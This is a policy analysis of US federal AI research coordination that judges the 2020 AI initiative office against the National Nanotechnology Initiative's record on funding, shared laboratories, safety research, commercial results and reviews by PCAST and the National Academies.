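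A separate body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, tests the most advanced AI models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and reorganised it in June 2025. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI companies and evaluates their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It is also the industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing and research. The 2020 Act had made the AI office the contact for outsiders on the initiative's activities, but CAISI is now the more useful contact for a company with a new model to test.

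The government's own use of AI is coordinated separately. A 2025 presidential memo required OMB to set up a council of agencies' chief AI officers, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use instead of "AI".

The following month he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy at the White House. Clayton leads a new "Super Intelligence Force" that will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others (NPR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). Its task is much wider than coordinating research, but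 it overlaps with the AI office's role as a point of contact.

It is unclear whether the AI office still operates separately. The National Science and Technology Council's May 2026 supplement serves as the AI initiative's annual report to Congress, but its title no longer mentions the AI office. The opening pages name no director for the office, and the list of abbreviations includes the 2020 Act but not the office. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same pages also leave out NITRD's coordination office. The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, has menu entries for the action plan, education and a student competition, but none for the office.

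None of this proves that OSTP closed the office, which the law still requires. But the law lets OSTP "designate" an office instead of creating one, so OSTP could assign the duties to its ordinary staff. By late 2026 it had most likely done so, and the AI office existed mainly in name.

The annual AI report was affected too, and came out about nine months late. The Act requires it within 90 days of the President's budget, which went to Congress on May 2, 2025, so it was due by the end of July 2025. The report also notes that its 2026 figures may not match what agencies finally received.

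The contents raise questions that a working coordination office might have been expected to answer. The $7.8 billion requested for computing research is about a third less than the $11.6 billion estimated for fiscal 2025, and NSF's part falls by more than half. The compilers attribute the reductions mainly to efficiency savings and to a tendency for final spending to exceed requests. That tendency explains little of the reduction, since the fiscal 2025 request of $11.2 billion was only about $0.4 billion below the later estimate, while the proposed cut is $3.8 billion. Congress needed to know which research would stop and whether another agency would take it over, but the totals alone do not show this.

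### Reauthorising the 2020 Act

The initiative's legal authority runs until January 2031, but Congress has already begun to revise the Act. The House Science Committee held its January 2026 hearing on the action plan partly to prepare for reauthorisation. Since then, most of the interest has been in CAISI.

In April 2026, Representative Ted Lieu of California drafted a broad bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), that would write CAISI into the 2020 Act. It proposes $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2027, more than twice what NITRD's office cost in fiscal 2020. The centre would have to send Congress a yearly report with its budget, goals and the metrics for judging its work. It would gain no power to regulate companies, and the section on the centre would expire after six years. The bill's table of contents lists a council of chief AI officers and a section on coordination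 among agencies, but nothing on the AI office.

A narrower bill has advanced further in Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, also of California, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on June 18, 2026. A week later, the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 and sent it to the full House. Its official title, as given in *To amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2026) on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us, describes an amendment to the 2020 Act that would establish a centre on AI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as putting CAISI into law.

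The committee's unanimous vote suggests that members of both parties want a permanent centre for AI testing, though committee approval is an early step. Adding a centre to the Act would not by itself extend the initiative beyond 2031 or give the AI office a budget, but Congress could do both in the same bill. The office would cost little compared with the $10 million that Lieu proposes for the centre.

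## Judging the model by the nanotechnology record

A coordination office costs little, but it still has to be worth having. The NNI offers the best evidence on whether such an office is, because outsiders have reviewed it so often. The National Academies and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts, completed fourteen reviews between 2002 and 2025. Reviewers have tried to measure money, shared laboratories, joint plans, safety research and commercial results, only some of which have much to do with coordination.

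### The funding record

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026) reports nearly $47 billion in cumulative funding since 2001. That total includes the $1.45 billion the President proposed for fiscal 2026. It also appears to include about $5 billion in emergency COVID-19 funding, since the yearly totals without that money add up to only about $41 billion.

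The table gives the main points in the record. The 2001 figure comes from PCAST's *The Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023), the 2010 figure from Sargent's primer for Congress, *Nanotechnology* (2016), and the 2016 to 2022 figures from GAO. The rest come from the 2026 supplement.

| Fiscal year | Reported total | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About $0.5 billion | First year |
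| 2010 | $1.91 billion | Peak of regular funding before the pandemic |
| 2016 | $1.56 billion | |
| 2019 | $1.86 billion | |
| 2020 | $3.47 billion | Includes COVID-19 money |
| 2021 | $5.08 billion | Includes COVID-19 money; not final |
| 2022 | $1.98 billion | Not final |
| 2024 | $2.25 billion | |
| 2025 | $2.12 billion | Estimate |
| 2026 | $1.45 billion | President's request |

Pandemic money explains most of the jump in reported nanotechnology funding from $1.86 billion in 2019 to $5.08 billion in 2021. The initiative's ordinary funding barely changed in those years. Some COVID-19 vaccines carry their genetic material inside tiny fat particles, so a health agency that paid for vaccine development could report the money as nanotechnology. The year of the peak is uncertain. GAO's figures put it in 2021, but the 2026 supplement assigns $2.9 billion of the emergency money to 2020 and $1.7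 billion to 2021, which would move the peak to 2020.

Ordinary funding for nanotechnology has also gone up and down while its law, coordination office and committee stayed in place. Sargent calculated that it fell by 25% from 2010 to 2016, while federal research funding as a whole fell by less than 1%. His 2016 figure was an estimate, and GAO's later figure puts the drop at about 19%.

President Biden requested over $2.2 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative for fiscal 2025, the highest request to date according to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2025 Budget* (2024). A year later President Trump requested about a third less. Under his proposal, NSF's share would fall from $404 million to $131 million, while the Pentagon's would rise from $361 million to $394 million. The coordination office doesn't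 make these decisions, so the totals are poor evidence of how well it works.

### Shared laboratories

Nanotechnology research needs clean rooms and electron microscopes that many universities and small firms cannot afford. The government supports five Energy Department centres, an NSF network of 16 university sites, and laboratories at NIST and the National Institutes of Health. PCAST reports that researchers used the NSF sites for nearly a million hours in fiscal 2022, and that people from outside the network accounted for a quarter of that time.

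The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* concentrated on these laboratories. Its 13-member committee worked for about nine months, held 14 public sessions and requested data from laboratories that NSF and the Energy Department fund. The review found that each NSF site receives about $1 million, while an advanced electron microscope costs $3 million to $4 million, plus $200,000 to $300,000 a year for servicing. No site can buy one with NSF's support alone. The fiscal 2026 request would make this worse by giving NSF only $4.2 million for all nanotechnology infrastructure, about a quarter of what the 16 sites have been receiving.

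The committee also found no single list of the country's nanotechnology laboratories and equipment. Researchers had to search separate websites for laboratories with different access rules. The list's absence is a matter of fact, even though the committee's members were largely specialists, who might be expected to favour more spending on laboratories. A coordination office needs no power over agency budgets to compile such a list, but this one had not done so more than two decades after the initiative began. The committee asked the office to carry out a census and publish a map. In April 2026 the initiative was still considering the recommendations.

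### Safety research and joint plans

Some nanomaterials are small enough to enter cells, and a few may pass from the blood into the brain. Research on these risks is a good test of coordination because it concerns both research agencies and regulators, and each agency can easily leave it to the others.

For fiscal 2006 the initiative reported $37.7 million of research on environmental, health and safety risks, or 3% of its total. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) checked that figure project by project at five agencies, which provided 96% of the money. The auditors read abstracts and grant applications, judged each project independently, and discussed the doubtful ones with the agencies. They concluded that 22 of the 119 projects were not mainly about risk. Those 22 had received about $7 million, roughly a fifth of the reported risk funding.

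Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Officials had put them under safety because they had no better category and no guidance on dividing a project's cost between categories. The total was unreliable because it included these projects and left out some relevant research, including work at agencies that do not usually fund research. The auditors did not find that agencies had deliberately inflated it.

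GAO recommended better guidance. OSTP generally agreed with the findings but issued no new guidance, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) reported that 18% of the 2010 projects reviewed were not clearly directed at risks. The words "not clearly" make this finding milder than the one in 2008, but the cause was the same. Reported safety spending had risen from about $38 million to $90 million. Misreporting probably does not explain that rise, because the share of doubtful projects was similar in both years. Still, OSTP and its coordination office, not the agencies, were responsible for writing the guidance, and they had not done so in four years.

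The joint planning went better. A safety working group included 16 research and regulatory agencies, and GAO found in 2008 that the group's frequent meetings had led agencies to sponsor research and workshops together. Officials credited this cooperation to the group's stable membership and its members' expertise. In 2012, most outside respondents to GAO's questionnaire rated the latest safety strategy somewhat or very effective.

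The strategy had no performance measures, targets or deadlines, and no adequate estimate of what the research would cost. GAO asked OSTP to supply them. In June 2016 an official of the initiative confirmed that the targets and estimates were still missing, and GAO closed both recommendations as not implemented. As a result, outsiders could not tell how much progress the agencies had made toward identifying dangerous materials, although the agencies could show that they had worked together.

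Joint planning has not protected safety funding either. In 2024 agencies spent $53.9 million on "responsible development", the budget category that now includes safety research. The 2026 request is $15.5 million, which would cut the category from 2.4% of the initiative's total to 1.1%. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, whose director co-chaired the safety working group in 2024, would go from $10.5 million to zero.

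### Commercial results

In 2017, more than 3,700 American companies described nanotechnology research as their main business. They employed over 171,000 people and had $42 billion in revenue, according to census data that both PCAST and the National Academies cite. These figures leave out companies for which nanotechnology is only part of the business, such as most large chipmakers, so they understate the field's economic importance. But they do not show how much of the revenue resulted from federal research, let alone from coordinating it.

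The National Academies also cite a study, commissioned by the initiative, that puts nanotechnology companies' revenue from 2002 to 2022 at close to $1 trillion, against about $40 billion of government investment. This 25-to-1 ratio does not measure the return on that investment, because revenue is not profit and the companies also spent their own money on research, factories and staff.

Estimates of the world market are even less useful. In 2008 GAO quoted a forecast of $2.6 trillion by 2014, and in 2012 it quoted one of $3 trillion by 2020. The Congressional Research Service reports that the consulting firm Lux Research estimated 2012 revenue from products containing nanotechnology at $731 billion, then forecast $4.4 trillion by 2018. Such figures depend heavily on whether an analyst counts the whole price of a product or only the part that nanotechnology adds.

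Sargent noted in 2016 that good data on revenue and market share were not widely available, so analysts relied on research spending, papers and patents. By those measures the United States appeared to lead overall, although China and the European Union had each passed it in papers. He described most applications as modest improvements to existing products, such as stain-resistant clothes and lighter car parts, with microchips and computer storage as important exceptions.

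The Congressional Research Service also records criticisms that the initiative does too little to bring research to market, that its spending distorts decisions better left to the market, and that it has been slow to deal with risks. The first two criticisms conflict, and the commercial data are too weak to settle either. GAO's audits give some support to the third.

### PCAST's advice to end the law

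In August 2023 PCAST recommended that the President work with Congress to "sunset or substantially revise" the 2003 Act. It wanted to keep the interagency subcommittee but suggested that Congress could drop the required outside reviews and the annual supplement. Its working group, led by executives of the chip companies AMD and Nvidia, drew on interviews with 12 agencies, publication counts, and project data from NSF and the National Institutes of Health.

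The main reason was that the field had matured. Agencies once invited proposals for research on nanotechnology itself. Now they more often describe a problem, such as making a lighter heat shield for a spacecraft, and nanotechnology is one possible solution. This is a good argument for revising a law written for a new field. PCAST also noted that funding had levelled off at $1.8 billion to $1.9 billion a year from 2019 to 2022, excluding COVID-19 money. That evidence looks weaker now, since funding rose to $2.25 billion in 2024.

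The cost of the reviews is a poor reason to end them. Each review costs $1.5 million to $2 million and one is due about every two years, so they cost at most $1 million a year, or less than 0.05% of research spending. Without the reviews and the supplement, Congress would lack much of the evidence it needs to decide whether the initiative should continue.

The National Academies reached nearly the opposite conclusion two years later. Their committee agreed that nanotechnology was no longer an emerging field, but urged Congress to renew the initiative as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure", focused on the laboratories. It called the coordination office "critically important" because no agency or scientific discipline would argue for the field on its own. The two reviews disagree mainly about whether a mature field needs less management, as PCAST thought, or someone to look after what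 the government has already built, as the National Academies thought.

Congress had followed neither recommendation by April 2026, when the initiative published its latest annual report under the Act. Congressional inaction on the Act is normal. Bills to renew it failed in three Congresses between 2007 and 2014, and agencies kept funding the research after the Act's spending authorisations ran out.

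### What the office added

Agencies would probably have funded most of this research without a coordination office. From 1985 to 1990, NSF and the National Institutes of Health each supported 100 or fewer nanotechnology projects a year, with budgets of about $50 million each in 2021 dollars. PCAST found that there were 400 to 500 projects a year and budgets of $100 million to $200 million by the end of the 1990s, before the initiative began. The agencies had their own reasons to pay for this work, and the initiative grew out of projects they were already running.

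The initiative as a whole has a stronger claim to credit than the office does. Funding roughly quadrupled between 2001 and 2010. A President's public commitment, followed by a law, may well have persuaded agencies and Congress to spend more. But some of the increase may be relabelling, because agencies and scientists had good reason to call their work nanotechnology once the subject was a national priority.

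Publication counts have the same weakness. The National Academies' committee found that the share of papers using words beginning with "nano" grew rapidly from 2004 to 2009, and attributed this growth to the 2003 Act. But the data cover papers worldwide, and more than 49 other countries had started nanotechnology programmes by 2011. An American law can explain only part of the growth, even if some of those countries were following the American example.

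The best evidence for the office itself comes from PCAST's interviews in June and July 2023. Agency representatives most often praised the initiative for connecting them with agencies they would not otherwise deal with. They also said that interagency committees without this kind of staff were less effective. This is the closest the record comes to comparing coordination with and without an office, but it is the opinion of people who benefit from the staff's work. Their opinion is also hard to reconcile with PCAST's advice, since the Act guarantees the staff.

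The office's $2.9 million budget in fiscal 2020 was about the price of one advanced electron microscope, so preventing one unnecessary microscope purchase a year would pay for it. None of these reviews shows that it did. The fair conclusion is that the office made cooperation easier at a low cost, and that its effect on the science is unknown.

### Does the record carry over to AI?

The argument for using the model again is that nanotechnology flourished under a coordinated initiative, coordination helped, and AI is similar enough to benefit in the same way. Nanotechnology did flourish, but there is little evidence that coordination helped. AI is similar to nanotechnology in one important respect, which is that both are general-purpose fields that many agencies need and none controls. Agencies that benefit from comparing plans for microscopes should also benefit from comparing plans for data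 sets and computers.

The biggest difference between nanotechnology and AI is private spending. Lux Research estimates that companies worldwide first outspent governments on nanotechnology research in 2010. In 2014, governments still provided $7.9 billion of the $17.7 billion total, or 45%, according to an estimate that Sargent cites. Agencies that coordinated their nanotechnology grants were therefore coordinating a large part of the field. Private companies pay for nearly all the development of the most advanced AI models, and a committee of federal agencies cannot redirect their money. The committee can still influence academic research and work that companies have little reason to fund, but these make up a much smaller part of AI than they did of nanotechnology.

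AI also changes too fast for this kind of reporting. The nanotechnology supplement of April 2026 came out eleven months after the budget it accompanied went to Congress, and its newest figures on small-business awards were for 2023. PCAST's 2023 review relied on company data from 2017. Such delays did limited harm in a field where discoveries could take decades to reach the market. AI companies release new leading models within months of one another, so a report that late may describe outdated priorities. The speed of AI is less of a problem for the coordination itself, because a working group can meet whenever it needs to, and for basic research, because grants run for years regardless of the industry's pace.

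Other questions call for binding rules, such as whether a company may release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The NNI had no power to set such rules. Agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency were responsible for regulating the risks of nanomaterials, and GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2010) covers the EPA's difficulties with that task. The safety working group could bring regulators and researchers together, but the regulators had to act under their own laws. It is much less clear which agency has that authority over advanced AI models, so better coordination could still leave no one responsible for the hardest decisions.

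Defenders of the 2020 Act can reply that Congress set up the AI initiative to coordinate research and that it should be judged on that. This is a good answer to the complaint about binding rules, since Congress can give regulatory powers to another body and few people would call the nanotechnology office a failure for not regulating chemicals. It is a weaker answer on private spending, because the Act's goal of trustworthy AI also covers private systems. An office could coordinate federal research very well and still have little effect on those systems.
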